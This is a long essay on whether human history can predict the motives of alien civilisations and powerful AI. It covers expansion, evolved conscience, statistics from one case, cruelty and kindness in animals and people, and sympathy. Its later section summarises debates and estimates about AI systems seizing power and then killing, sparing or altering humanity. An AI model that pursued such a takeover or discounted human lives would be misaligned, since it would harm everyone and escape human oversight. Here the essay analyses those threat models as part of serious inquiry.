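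The values most at risk are those that treat expansion itself as a harm. Some people might regard settling an untouched planet as a kind of pollution, or refuse to launch until they were sure that their colonies wouldn't create great suffering. How much such a delay would matter depends on their rivals. In an expansion lasting a billion years, a civilisation that spent the first million years deliberating would lose about 0.3 per cent of the volume it could have filled. But a single faction that waited a million years while others left at a tenth of the speed of light would find the whole galaxy taken.

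Selection within a civilisation can therefore be far stronger than selection between civilisations, provided its factions are free to compete. If a government fixed everyone's values before the first ships left, only the weaker selection between civilisations would remain. Unity also affects values in this way, since a united civilisation could keep scruples that a divided one might lose.

The winners need not be aggressive towards everyone. Expanding civilisations would eventually meet, and those that could share space might keep growing while those that insisted on sole control had to stop and fight. Sharing might also favour civilisations that leave little trace, since a visibly transformed region could look like the work of a conqueror.

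Lane expects advanced civilisations to have little interest in widespread colonisation, because they could meet their material needs at home. Lane and the selection argument could both be right, because Lane is describing what most civilisations would do, while the selection argument concerns those that hold most of the territory. If one civilisation in 100 expanded, Lane would be right about the other 99, but the one that expanded would hold nearly every inhabited star.

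The selection argument depends less on human nature than the others do. It requires only some variation in values and a chance to spread, so human history is useful mainly as evidence that values vary. The argument supports only the claim that the largest civilisations probably don't have final values that forbid expansion. It doesn't show whether they want expansion for its own sake or for some other purpose.

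### Opposite forecasts from the same record

In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a television documentary that contact with aliens would be too risky. He compared their arrival to Columbus's in the Americas, as the Associated Press reported in *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking* (2010), and suggested that advanced aliens might be nomads looking for planets to conquer. He imagined them living in massive ships after using up their home planet's resources, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010). To see how intelligent life might become dangerous, he said, "we only have to look at ourselves". The philosopher Julian Savulescu puts the point conditionally, saying that aliens are likely to be aggressive if they are anything like humans, but adds that they might be thoroughly different.

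Hawking selected two facts from human history: strong societies have often ruined weaker ones on meeting them, and humans use up what they have and look for more. But the comparison with Columbus is less exact than it seems. Disease caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and it spread because Europeans and Native Americans belonged to one species. The conquerors also wanted gold, land and labour, which were worth the voyage. A civilisation that could cross interstellar space might be able to get its materials at home with much less effort.

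In 1983 Sagan and the astronomer William Newman drew on a different part of the human record, the invention of nuclear weapons and the restraint that has so far prevented a nuclear war. They argued that civilisations must learn restraint to survive their own weapons, and that this restraint would have to be almost universal, since a single reckless state could end a civilisation. They concluded that the only civilisations old enough to colonise much of the galaxy would be those least inclined to conquer it.

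The psychologist Albert Harrison was also hopeful, Live Science reported, because he believed that human societies were moving towards peaceful coexistence, whereas Hawking treated conquest as a lasting human trait. Harrison thought that greedy civilisations might collapse, or that coalitions of others might hold them back.

Survival does select among civilisations, as Sagan and Newman say, but it may favour only restraint towards those who can hit back. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war while fighting or arming others in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. A civilisation could show the same restraint among its own rival powers and still treat a much weaker planet as Hawking feared. Sagan and Newman's argument, like Hawking's comparison, supports a forecast about behaviour more strongly than one about final values.

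To choose between these forecasts, we would need to know which of the human conditions would recur. A great difference in power probably would recur. Lane cites an estimate that the median potentially habitable planet in the galaxy is about two billion years older than the Earth, so any visitors would probably be far ahead of us. But a difference in power doesn't determine how the stronger side behaves, even among humans. India could easily take over North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants hunt with bows and reject contact, but it forbids outsiders to land there.

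## The case that human behaviour is a poor guide

India's restraint towards North Sentinel Island depends partly on an idea of what the strong owe the weak. Another intelligent species might have just as strong a sense of duty but feel obliged to act differently. Charles Darwin argued in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874) that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

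### An evolved conscience

Real worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their daughter queens. Darwin thought these instincts evolved because they served the community. In his example, he adds human intelligence to them and asks what kind of conscience would result.

Darwin believed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect approached ours. Such an animal enjoys the company of its fellows and feels some sympathy for them. When it can remember and compare its past actions, it will notice that it sometimes followed a passing desire, such as hunger, instead of its social instincts. The animal then feels something like remorse, because the hunger has faded and is hard to recall, while the social instincts are always present and were left unsatisfied. Language then lets the community tell each member how to behave, and habit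 makes obedience easier.

This process does not determine what a creature will feel obliged to do. An intelligent bee that had spared a brother on a passing impulse might later regret it. Darwin compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, which various animals have even though they admire very different things.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution to the problem of population. Darwin replied that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bees' method would be milder. The writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. She feared that human virtue would not survive general acceptance of his theory. That is a worry about the theory's effects and doesn't show that it is false. (The philosopher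 Sharon Street has since used the influence of evolution on our values to argue against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks.)

Darwin also observed that social animals direct their sympathy towards members of their own community, not their whole species. A civilisation might therefore be full of loyal, self-sacrificing individuals who feel nothing for outsiders. Even if we learned that its members had a conscience, we would not know whether they would apply it to their treatment of us.

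But Darwin claimed similarity as well as difference. He expected bees, dogs and humans all to feel an inner conflict between a lasting instinct and a passing one, and he knew that feeling mainly from the human case. His theory also covers only social animals, so it gives no reason to expect a conscience in an intelligent species that evolved from solitary hunters.

### The space of possible minds

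Hive-bees at least share ancestors with us. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying "the space of possible minds", as Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the idea to argue against projecting human traits onto other minds. He pictures all possible minds as points in a vast space, with humans packed into a tiny dot. Humans have to be alike because they reproduce sexually. A complex organ needs many genes that work together, so a child who inherited half the genes for each of two brain designs would not have a working brain.

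Yudkowsky considers only minds whose design would fit into a trillion bits. There are about two to the power of a trillion such designs, and any one of them could disprove a claim that all minds do something or prove a claim that at least one does.

This is a good reason to distrust claims about every possible mind, but a weaker reason to think that the minds that actually exist are unlike ours, because a kind of mind could make up most of the possibilities and still be rare. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, for example, but people usually write sentences. Yampolskiy treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many of them. In that case we can't even treat all minds as equally likely, because it is impossible to spread probability equally over an infinite list of programs. To say what a typical mind is like, we would have to know which processes produce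 minds and how often.

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky also points out that nobody understands a human brain well enough to calculate what it will do. Instead, we predict other people by "empathic inference", which means making our own brain imitate theirs. We imagine their beliefs and their anger, and notice what we would then want to do. This works fairly well because both brains contain the same machinery, but it fails for a mind that has emotions we have never felt or lacks some of ours. An alien with no sense of humour, for example, could watch a Marx Brothers film closely and have no idea why anyone would choose to see it.

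The failure is hard to notice, because an imagined alien always does something that makes sense to the person imagining it. The astronomer Djorgovski (2025) lists many examples in *Imagining the Alien*. In the early days of radio, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed they had picked up signals from Mars, and Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. But they were working at frequencies of a few kilohertz, and radio waves at those frequencies cannot pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Djorgovski remarks that people always expect aliens to communicate with the technology of the day.

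Natural selection may have favoured people who see purposes where there are none. Paul Wason, in Vakoch's collection *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), borrows an example from the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie. A walker who mistakes a rock for a bear loses very little, but the opposite mistake may be fatal.

These arguments count against using empathy to predict what aliens would do, but other methods remain. Biologists once explained evolution by asking what it "wanted", and they made progress when they used mathematics instead. The rule for when animals help their relatives predicts the results of natural selection, even though natural selection has no feelings. Similar reasoning might predict some of what aliens do, provided it starts from their circumstances rather than ours.

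### Motives after biology

Darwin's bees would have acquired their duties through natural selection, but some civilisations may no longer be subject to it. *Cosmos and Culture*, a NASA collection edited by Steven Dick and Mark Lupisella, raises the possibility that machines are now the predominant form of intelligence in the universe. Ćirković argues that in such a "postbiological" civilisation, most of the motives we know from living things would no longer serve a purpose.

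His examples are the drives to survive until one can reproduce, to leave many healthy offspring, to protect infants and to fill every available habitat. These drives spread because animals that had them left more descendants. In a society of digital minds, anybody could easily make a copy. There would be no genes to pass on, and words such as "parent" and "kin" might change their meaning completely. Ćirković therefore thinks many forecasters of the far future contradict themselves. They explain human expansion by evolution, then expect descendants who have escaped biology to still want the same things, with better technology. He argues that if humans spread over the Earth because of natural selection, nobody can assume that minds no longer subject to it will spread over the galaxy.

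The weak point in this argument is that a motive can persist after its original cause is gone. People who use contraception still want sex, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. Copied human minds would begin with human desires, including some that no longer served any purpose. Those desires would disappear only if the minds edited them out, lost them gradually or were replaced by minds without them.

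Selection might also return in a new form. Ćirković says that copying would face only some very general energy requirements, but those could be enough for selection to act. Suppose two kinds of digital mind share a limited power supply, and one kind makes 1 per cent more copies of itself each year. If they begin in equal numbers, that kind will outnumber the other by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 years. The winners would want more copies for reasons that have nothing to do with genes or infants, yet their behaviour might look very familiar. A government could prevent this by controlling who makes copies, so whether the old motives survive depends partly on whether the civilisation is united.

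Ćirković suggests that efficiency and the pursuit of knowledge would replace them, drawing on Dick's principle that societies will improve intelligence whenever they can. But the desire for knowledge may be as particular to humans as the desire for land. Ćirković admits that we can never be sure our ideas are free of human bias, because we have no standard to compare them with. His argument removes one reason to expect expansion without giving an equally strong reason to expect restraint.

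### What one case can tell us

Astrobiologists know of only one planet with life, a limitation Vakoch calls the "N = 1 Problem" in *Astrobiology, History, and Society*. Statistics can show how much we can infer from a single case.

Suppose a share *θ* of all civilisations have some trait, such as a history of war. Before looking at any of them, we treat every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being what one believes before seeing the evidence. We then examine one civilisation, our own, and find the trait. If we are a random pick, the chance of this result is *θ* itself, so high values of *θ* become more likely in proportion. The new probability density is

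*f*(*θ*) = 2*θ*

and its mean is

∫₀¹ *θ* × 2*θ* d*θ* = 2/3

Our best estimate of the share of civilisations that habitually wage war has risen from a half to two-thirds. But the probability that the share is below any value *x* is now *x*², so the 95 per cent interval, which leaves out 2.5 per cent at each end, runs from about 0.16 (one civilisation in six) to 0.99 (nearly all of them).

The estimate also applies to only one trait at a time. If ten traits vary independently and each has a two-thirds chance of appearing in the next civilisation we meet, the chance that it has all ten is about 1.7 per cent. Even if most human traits are common, a civilisation with all of them could be rare.

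A different prior can make one case much more informative. Suppose we thought biology was equally likely to give a trait a share of 99 per cent or 1 per cent, with nothing in between. Finding the trait in humans would then make us 99 per cent sure that it was nearly universal. Someone impressed by convergent evolution might hold such a view about eyes. But their confidence would come mostly from the study of eyes in many lineages, and the human case would only help them choose between the two shares.

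All this assumes that we are a random pick. Some traits may help a species reach the point of asking about other civilisations at all. If species with the trait are *k* times as likely to get that far, the chance that a species asking the question has it is

*kθ* / (*kθ* + 1 − *θ*)

and the observation is worth less as *k* grows:

| How the trait affects the chance of asking | Estimated share of civilisations with it |
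|---|---|
| No effect | 0.67 |
| Ten times as likely to ask | 0.56 |
| Only species with the trait can ask | 0.50 |

In the last case we were certain to find the trait in ourselves, however rare it is, so we have learned nothing and the estimate stays at a half. Some philosophers disagree, holding that our existence is itself evidence for a universe with many observers like us, which would restore the estimate of two-thirds. The choice between these views matters most for traits such as curiosity and cooperation, which astronomy probably requires. A taste for revenge may matter less to whether a species develops astronomy, so humans could be closer to a fair sample for that trait.

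There are more than eight billion humans, but they are not eight billion independent cases. They share ancestors, a planet and much of their history. If *n* individuals come from one species, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them compared with individuals drawn from all species, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases when we estimate an average across species. With eight billion people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to two. With a correlation of 0.9 it comes to 1.1. Counting more people hardly helps, just as measuring every grain of sand on one beach says little about the sand on others. We can't measure *ρ* either, since that would require a second intelligent species to compare with ours.

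Djorgovski hopes we can learn something about extraterrestrial minds from AI, which he considers effectively an alien intelligence. AI might show that a mind can work in ways ours doesn't. But systems that learn from human writing are correlated with us too, so their human-like habits would be weak evidence about minds that developed without us.

### How people choose their analogies

Anthropologists have criticised how other scholars use the human case. They point out that anyone who says aliens would act "as humans do" has had to choose which humans to use as the model.

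The Canadian anthropologist Kathryn Denning examines this choice in *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013), a chapter of Vakoch's *Astrobiology, History, and Society*. She reports that the writer Michael Michaud found that optimists and pessimists about contact each pick the historical cases that suit them. Pessimists cite Columbus or the conquest of the Aztecs. Optimists can cite medieval Europe's recovery of ancient Greek science, in which people learned from a distant civilisation without meeting it. Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley objected that this case makes such learning look too easy. They suggested Mayan inscriptions instead, which modern scholars deciphered only after a long struggle.

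Even people who share a method can reach opposite conclusions. Vakoch recounts that, around 1800, the astronomer William Herschel and the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel both judged whether the Sun and the Moon were inhabited by comparing them with the Earth. Herschel thought both were, because he could see mountains on the Moon and believed the Sun had solid ground beneath its clouds. Hegel thought neither was, because he gave more weight to their differences from the Earth, such as the lack of water.

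Denning also questions how well we know the human cases. A comparison of archaeological atlases from the 1970s and 1980s found that they devoted at least half of their coverage to Europe and the Near East. The Americas received 13.5 per cent, sub-Saharan Africa 10 per cent and India 4.5 per cent. People who drew lessons from "human history" at that time relied on a lopsided record. The Planetary Society's *Doing SETI Better by Understanding Ourselves* similarly criticises the habit of treating Columbus as the model explorer. Other humans had settled nearly every habitable part of the planet thousands of years before continental Europeans learned to cross the open ocean.

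Experts can misunderstand even a living human society. In a chapter of Vakoch's 2014 collection, the anthropologist John Traphagan describes how Ruth Benedict studied Japan for the US government during the Second World War. Unable to go there, she interviewed Japanese Americans in internment camps, who were understandably cautious with a representative of the government that had locked them up. She also took Japanese words and ideas out of context and used them to explain almost all Japanese behaviour. Her book, *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), nevertheless became a foundation of Western scholarship on Japan. Traphagan thinks that what its readers took for Japanese culture was partly Benedict's own creation.

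Traphagan adds that many anthropologists now see culture as something fluid that people constantly remake, rather than as separate units that determine what their members do. If "Japanese culture" is too simple an idea to predict what Japanese people will do, "human culture" is an even worse basis for predicting what aliens will do. It would be equally mistaken to assume that an alien species has a single culture. Traphagan (2020), in *SETI, Cultural Evolution, and the Star Trek Imaginary*, argues that a picture of the future associated with *Star Trek* has shaped how scientists think about and justify the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

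Denning is more sympathetic to the scientists in an earlier paper, *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006). She suggests that physical scientists make bold conjectures because they expect a test to correct them, while historians are more cautious because they rarely get one. Both habits are useful, but she thinks that scientists in this field rely too readily on a single analogy when they could compare many cultures, and that they extrapolate too far. An old example of such extrapolation comes from the astronomer Christiaan Huygens. In 1698 he took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds of water, then inferred rain, plants, animals and finally rational beings who built houses and studied astronomy. A chain of ten inferences, each 90 per cent likely given the one before, has only about a 35 per cent chance of being correct throughout.

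Comparing human cultures can expose bad generalisations, such as many writers' assumption that intelligent beings will develop advanced technology as soon as they can. Denning argues that human groups with the same mental abilities have followed very different paths, and that some lived well with simple tools until outsiders forced them to change. Complex technology may not have developed without pressure from the climate of the last Ice Age. However, the archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven early civilisations and found important similarities as well as differences, which suggests that human societies are not infinitely variable. Because all seven were human, his comparison can't show which similarities depend on being human.

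By 2013 Denning had come to doubt the value of forecasting contact. She compared it to ancient divination from animal entrails and proposed that scholars spend their time protecting the search itself. But people who decide whether to send messages to the stars act on some view of who might be listening, even if they stay silent. A rough forecast that they can criticise is better than one they have never examined.

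### What ignorance allows

Michaud accepted that analogies mislead but saw little alternative to them. The chapter *History* (2018) quotes him saying that until we have confirmed information about extraterrestrials, we have "only two methods", analogy with ourselves and probability based on human history and behaviour. He overlooks general theory, such as the laws of physics, the mathematics of natural selection and the logic of instrumental goals, which applies to beings with no human history. Djorgovski, who criticises projection, accepts that mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be universal, and that convergent evolution produces similar behaviour on Earth, though only in an environment that all its species share.

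If we know nothing about other minds, we also can't be confident that they are unlike us. In the calculation with a uniform prior, finding a trait in humans leaves only a 0.25 per cent chance that fewer than one civilisation in 20 has it. A person who insists that aliens share none of our motives needs evidence just as much as Hawking did. Ćirković needs it too when he expects biological motives to become marginal, but Djorgovski needs less because he suggests only that advanced aliens may have no interest in us.

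This reply works best for broad traits. A uniform prior is reasonable for "has fought wars", but it would be absurd to start with even odds on a very specific trait. Yudkowsky mentions a *Star Trek* episode in which aliens have independently written the preamble to the US Constitution, word for word. The more detailed a forecast is, the lower its starting probability should be, and a single human example can't raise it very far. "They will protect some of their companions" is therefore a much safer forecast than "they will send missionaries".

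Several kinds of inference are still valid despite these objections. One case can prove that something is possible, so we know from the human case that a species can build radio telescopes while fighting wars and running hospitals. One case can also refute a general rule. Some human groups kept simple tools for tens of thousands of years, which shows that human-level intelligence doesn't always produce complex technology, at least on that timescale.

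We can also reason from causes, if we have independent reason to think the cause is present elsewhere. Darwin's account predicts that intelligent social animals will feel some duty to their own group, but not what that duty will be. Wason argues that any intelligent being will act on purposes and will have evolved to recognise purposes in others. Archaeologists can often tell that a stone is a tool without knowing what it was for, because its regular chips look planned. Humans and aliens might be able to recognise each other's tools in the same way, but neither could infer the other's wider values from a chipped stone.

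We can learn very little from human behaviour about how common a motive is among civilisations, or about what a particular civilisation wants. For that we would need facts about the civilisation itself, such as how its members reproduce, whether they depend on one another and whether they can rewrite their own desires. If we learned that a species lived like hive-bees, we could predict some of its duties better from the biology of bees than from all of human history.

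## Whether to expect cruelty, kindness or indifference

We can ask what members of a species would need in order to be cruel, kind or indifferent, even without knowing how the species lives. Cruelty means causing suffering for its own sake, so a cruel mind must recognise that its victim can suffer and want it to. Harming someone as a means to an end requires less. A farmer who poisons rats to save grain would be just as pleased if the rats moved away. A torturer who wants information has to know what the victim dreads, but doesn't have to enjoy the victim's suffering. Indifference means giving another's suffering no weight, which requires neither recognising the suffering nor wanting it. An indifferent mind may never have noticed that others suffer, or it may know and not care.

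Suppose an action would bring a mind a benefit *b* and cause someone else an amount of suffering *s*, and let *w* be the weight the mind gives to preventing that suffering. The mind will act if

*b* > *w* × *s*

An indifferent mind has a *w* of zero, so it will harm others for any benefit. A kind mind has a positive *w*, but will still cause harm if the benefit is large. A cruel mind has a negative *w*, and will harm others even when this leaves it somewhat worse off. We therefore can't infer much about motives from conquest and killing alone. We learn more from what a mind does when it would lose something by hurting others, or almost nothing by sparing them.

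### Killing among mammals

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) gives the broadest figures on how often mammals kill their own kind. The researchers collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present. The data include more than 4 million deaths, according to WNYC's *What Meerkat Murder Tells Us About Human Violence* (2016). For each species, the researchers calculated the percentage of deaths caused by other members of that species. The human figure includes war, murder, infanticide and execution.

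Such killing occurs in almost 40 per cent of the species, but on average it accounts for only 0.3 per cent of deaths. Related species tend to have similar rates, so the researchers used our place on the family tree to predict a rate for humans of 2 per cent, nearly seven times the average for mammals. Prehistoric bands and tribes roughly matched the prediction, but most historical periods were more violent than predicted, and modern states are less violent. Rates can evidently change a good deal whatever a species' ancestry. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which are equally close relatives of ours, also differ strongly from each other.

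An alien species would share no ancestors with mammals, so the prediction doesn't carry over to it. The finding that killing was more common in social and territorial species might still apply, since aliens could well be both. But when Gómez and colleagues added these two traits to their models, the human estimate rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent.

They also counted deaths without recording motives. Meerkats kill their own kind at the highest rate of any mammal, accounting for over 19 per cent of meerkat deaths, according to a chart in Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016). Many of the victims are pups. A dominant female often kills her subordinates' young, which leaves more helpers to feed her own. Yet meerkats also stand guard for one another, and feed and teach pups that aren't theirs. The death rate alone is a poor guide to the rest of their behaviour.

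### People who will pay to hurt

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) came closer to testing for cruelty itself. It reports two experiments, each with usable data from 71 psychology students. In the first, the students chose one of four unpleasant jobs. Nineteen chose to kill live pill bugs in a machine that made a crunching sound, 19 to hand the bugs to the experimenter for killing, 24 to clean dirty toilets and 9 to put up with ice water. The bugs had names, such as Muffin, and a hidden barrier kept them safe.

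Students who agreed more with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to choose bug killing. A score one standard deviation higher roughly doubled the odds. This result was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender and fear of bugs. Since more than half of the students chose to kill bugs or help kill them, many were probably just indifferent to bugs.

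In the second experiment, students played a reaction game against an opponent they believed to be another student. After each win they could blast the opponent with loud noise, although the opponent never chose to blast them. Of the 71 students, 39 had to count letters in paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast. Somebody with a *w* of zero wouldn't do this. Students with higher sadism scores did the chore more often, with a correlation of 0.40, while psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism had no clear effect. But when Buckels and colleagues analysed all these traits together, the result for sadism was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08). The experiment suggests that some ordinary people will do a small chore to hurt a stranger, but it is too small to show how many.

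In *Cruelty's rewards* (2006), Nell traces cruelty to predation. On this theory, predators that found the chase and struggle exciting would have hunted more keenly. Early humans came to feel the same excitement when they became hunters, and later generations found it in hurting one another. Nell, a psychologist who worked on preventing violence, told the Association for Psychological Science that the obstacle to prevention was "the lust in all of us to be cruel".

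Nell's definition of cruelty covers pain that people inflict deliberately, whether with indifference or delight. Ainslie (2006), in *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy*, objects that this groups different things under one name, since the thrill of a hunt isn't the same as savouring a victim's suffering. A cat can enjoy chasing a mouse without any idea that the mouse is in pain. Ainslie suggests that people may use cruelty to control their own sympathy. Kosloff, Greenberg and Solomon (2006), in *Considering the roles of affect and culture*, doubt that aggression is rewarding in itself. They think people may enjoy it when their culture gives it a meaning, for example as a heroic victory over evil.

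These theories lead to different predictions about other species. If Nell is right, intelligent descendants of hunters should be more prone to cruelty than intelligent descendants of grazers. If Ainslie is right, a species without sympathy would have no use for this kind of cruelty. If Kosloff and colleagues are right, we would need to know what the species believed. Human behaviour can't show which theory is right, because our ancestors hunted and we have both sympathy and culture.

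### Rescue and neglect

Some of the best-known animal evidence for kindness comes from rats. In 2011 the neuroscientists Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason shut a rat in a narrow tube with a door that only its free cagemate could open. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open it, compared with only 5 of 40 when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When the researchers added a second tube full of chocolate chips, the rats opened both and often left some of the chocolate for the companion they had released.

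The free rats may have opened the door for company rather than out of kindness. The team tested this by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening it. But they had already learned to open it when doing so brought contact. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues found that rats showed little interest in freeing a companion into a separate space unless freeing it had earlier led to contact.

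Whatever their motive, the rats helped selectively. In a later experiment by Bartal's team, white rats freed strangers of their own strain but not black-and-white strangers, unless they had lived with a black-and-white rat. White rats raised from birth among the other strain helped that strain but not their own. This fits Darwin's observation that social animals direct their sympathy towards their own community.

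Humans show how indifferent a species capable of sympathy can be. Figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization imply that people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. Together, that is roughly 20 to 30 animals a year for every human.

Hardly anyone buys chicken because the bird suffered, and most people would presumably prefer a painless substitute at the same price. Some would accept a higher price. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters backed a law against selling eggs from caged hens, when most eggs produced in the United States still came from cages. Many people seem to give a hen's suffering some weight, though less than the price difference in a shop, which would make their *w* in the rule positive but small.

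If we had to project one of these motives onto an unknown civilisation, indifference would be safer to assume than cruelty. Indifference can arise without a particular history of hunting or culture, and it probably causes far more of the harm that humans do to other animals than cruelty does. Even great suffering is therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted it.

### Sympathy in differently built minds

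In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky distinguishes "empathic inference", predicting people by imitating them in our own brains, from sympathy, sharing what they feel. Sympathy also gives us a reason to act. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in many situations, including ones her ancestors never met. Yudkowsky suggests that natural selection first favoured this response towards relatives and then extended it to allies, with whom our ancestors traded favours. This step was easy because the brain was already imitating other people to predict them.

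A machine could instead predict people by building a separate model of a human mind and calculating what the person would do, without feeling anything. To such a machine, a person would be like a device with levers, some of which produce coins while others fire a bullet. It might display a smile to pull a useful lever.

Yudkowsky warns that it would also be a mistake to imagine this machine as a hateful enemy. Human cruelty seems to use some of the same machinery as sympathy, since a cruel person also responds to the victim's pain, but with pleasure. A mind without that machinery might feel neither sympathy nor pleasure at another's pain. Yudkowsky allows that a significant fraction of evolved alien species might have sympathy. Those without it might still trade with us and keep treaties for fear of reprisal, but they would never be our friends.

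The argument shows that a mind could understand others without caring about them. Human sociopaths, whom Yudkowsky describes as having empathy without sympathy, may be an example. The argument is less convincing as a case that a mind without fellow feeling would be neither cruel nor kind. Such a mind could have a goal that refers to the welfare of others, with a positive or negative *w*. Its makers might have given it that goal. Or it might come from a lineage that did well by making threats, and that became willing to punish others even when doing so harmed it, because nobody believed its threats otherwise.

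Sympathy might also arise more easily than Yudkowsky supposes. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that empathy can be a side effect of learning which situations are good or bad for oneself. An animal that has learned that a trap is bad for it may respond in a similar but weaker way when it sees another animal in a trap, because the two situations look alike. Many learning minds would then begin with some empathy, which later selection or training might strengthen or remove. The essay concedes that humans have waged war throughout their history despite having empathy. The mechanism should also work best between creatures that resemble each other, and a wounded human may not look like anything an alien has experienced.

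### Sparing the weak

The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares disagree about whether human kindness towards weaker beings is a reason to expect some kindness from other powerful minds. They mainly discuss AI, but their arguments touch on aliens too. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to life. It could burn living things for energy, or enclose the Sun and let the Earth freeze. It might also try to stop humans from building a rival. He compares our position to that of horses after the invention of the car. Their numbers fell sharply, and those that remain are there because some people like horses.

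Christiano agrees that total indifference could be fatal but doubts that such indifference is likely. Christiano estimates that killing humanity would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on many odd purposes, including treating fictional characters well. With so little to gain from killing humanity, even a minute positive *w* could be enough for an AI to spare it.

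Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources a mind would use to help whatever weaker beings happen to exist get what they want. He thinks humans score well above one in a million on this measure, so it is odd to be confident that another mind would score a million times lower.

An obvious reply is that we single out kindness because we happen to have it, as we might expect aliens to eat ice cream because we do. Christiano answers that every species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind, so we didn't choose the question to suit ourselves. This is fair, but kindness may have helped our ancestors cooperate and so build a technological society. If so, kindness should be common among civilisations that evolved as ours did, though we could infer less about machines from the human example.

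Christiano also argues that minds with many messy preferences have many chances to include a kind one. If a mind has *n* independent preferences, and each has a probability *p* of being a concern for weaker beings, the chance that it has at least one such concern is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 preferences and a *p* of one in 1,000, this probability is about 63 per cent. The figure holds only if the preferences are independent. If they all grew out of a single drive, having 1,000 of them would raise the probability very little.

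Soares doubts that "caring a little" would lead to anything we would welcome, because there are so many ways to care a little. He expects that if humans met a young alien species, we would sooner teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists further possibilities. An AI might grant every wish, including the first one anyone made for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous.

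Christiano replies that most people would try something else if they found that others hated their help. Helpers who fear doing damage can also leave the weaker party alone. During the exchange, Soares moved towards the view that an AI with stray preferences might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano has the stronger case on whether humans would survive, since many kinds of caring would be enough for that, but Soares has the stronger case on whether the survivors would live well.

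A superintelligence that could easily spare the Earth might still not want to. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77.18, and he won't send you that just because he can afford it. The comparison works against anyone who argues only from how little sunlight we would need. But refusing to give a stranger $77 is different from killing them to save $77, which very few billionaires would do.

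Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough estimate of 85 per cent for the chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared about them or because they traded with others who did. It gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and suffices. One reader put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. These figures are guesses, and the wide gap between them reflects how little anyone knows.

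Competition is one reason a small motive to spare others might fail. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. A united civilisation could accept that delay with almost no loss. But if several powers were racing for the same resources, one that paused for a month might lose nearly everything to the others. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. So a divided civilisation might destroy a weaker species even if every faction would have preferred to spare it.

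Christiano's argument also applies mainly to beings who are merely in the way. Many people feel slight concern for hens, but people still cage them because they are useful. A civilisation as kind as ours might spare us if it had no use for us, but it might farm us if we were useful.

### Beauty

People also protect some parts of nature for their beauty, without necessarily caring about the animals that live there. A visitor to a pond may admire the water lilies and the frogs. If a pair of frogs produces 10,000 eggs in its lifetime and the population stays the same size, about 9,998 of the offspring die before they can breed. Many die too early to feel anything, and nobody knows how much a tadpole feels. But young birds and mammals also die in large numbers, from hunger, cold, disease and predators. Darwin wrote in 1860 that he could not believe a benevolent God had designed wasps whose young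 feed inside living caterpillars.

Most visitors don't think about this suffering, which is mostly small, brief and out of sight. They admire the scene or the species rather than any one frog. Another mind might share their admiration but notice the suffering. If it could perceive every animal in a forest as easily as we see the trees, it would have to care about the animals' suffering or knowingly disregard it. A mind that overlooked the suffering, as most visitors do, might create similar suffering in its own simulated or real worlds without wanting it.

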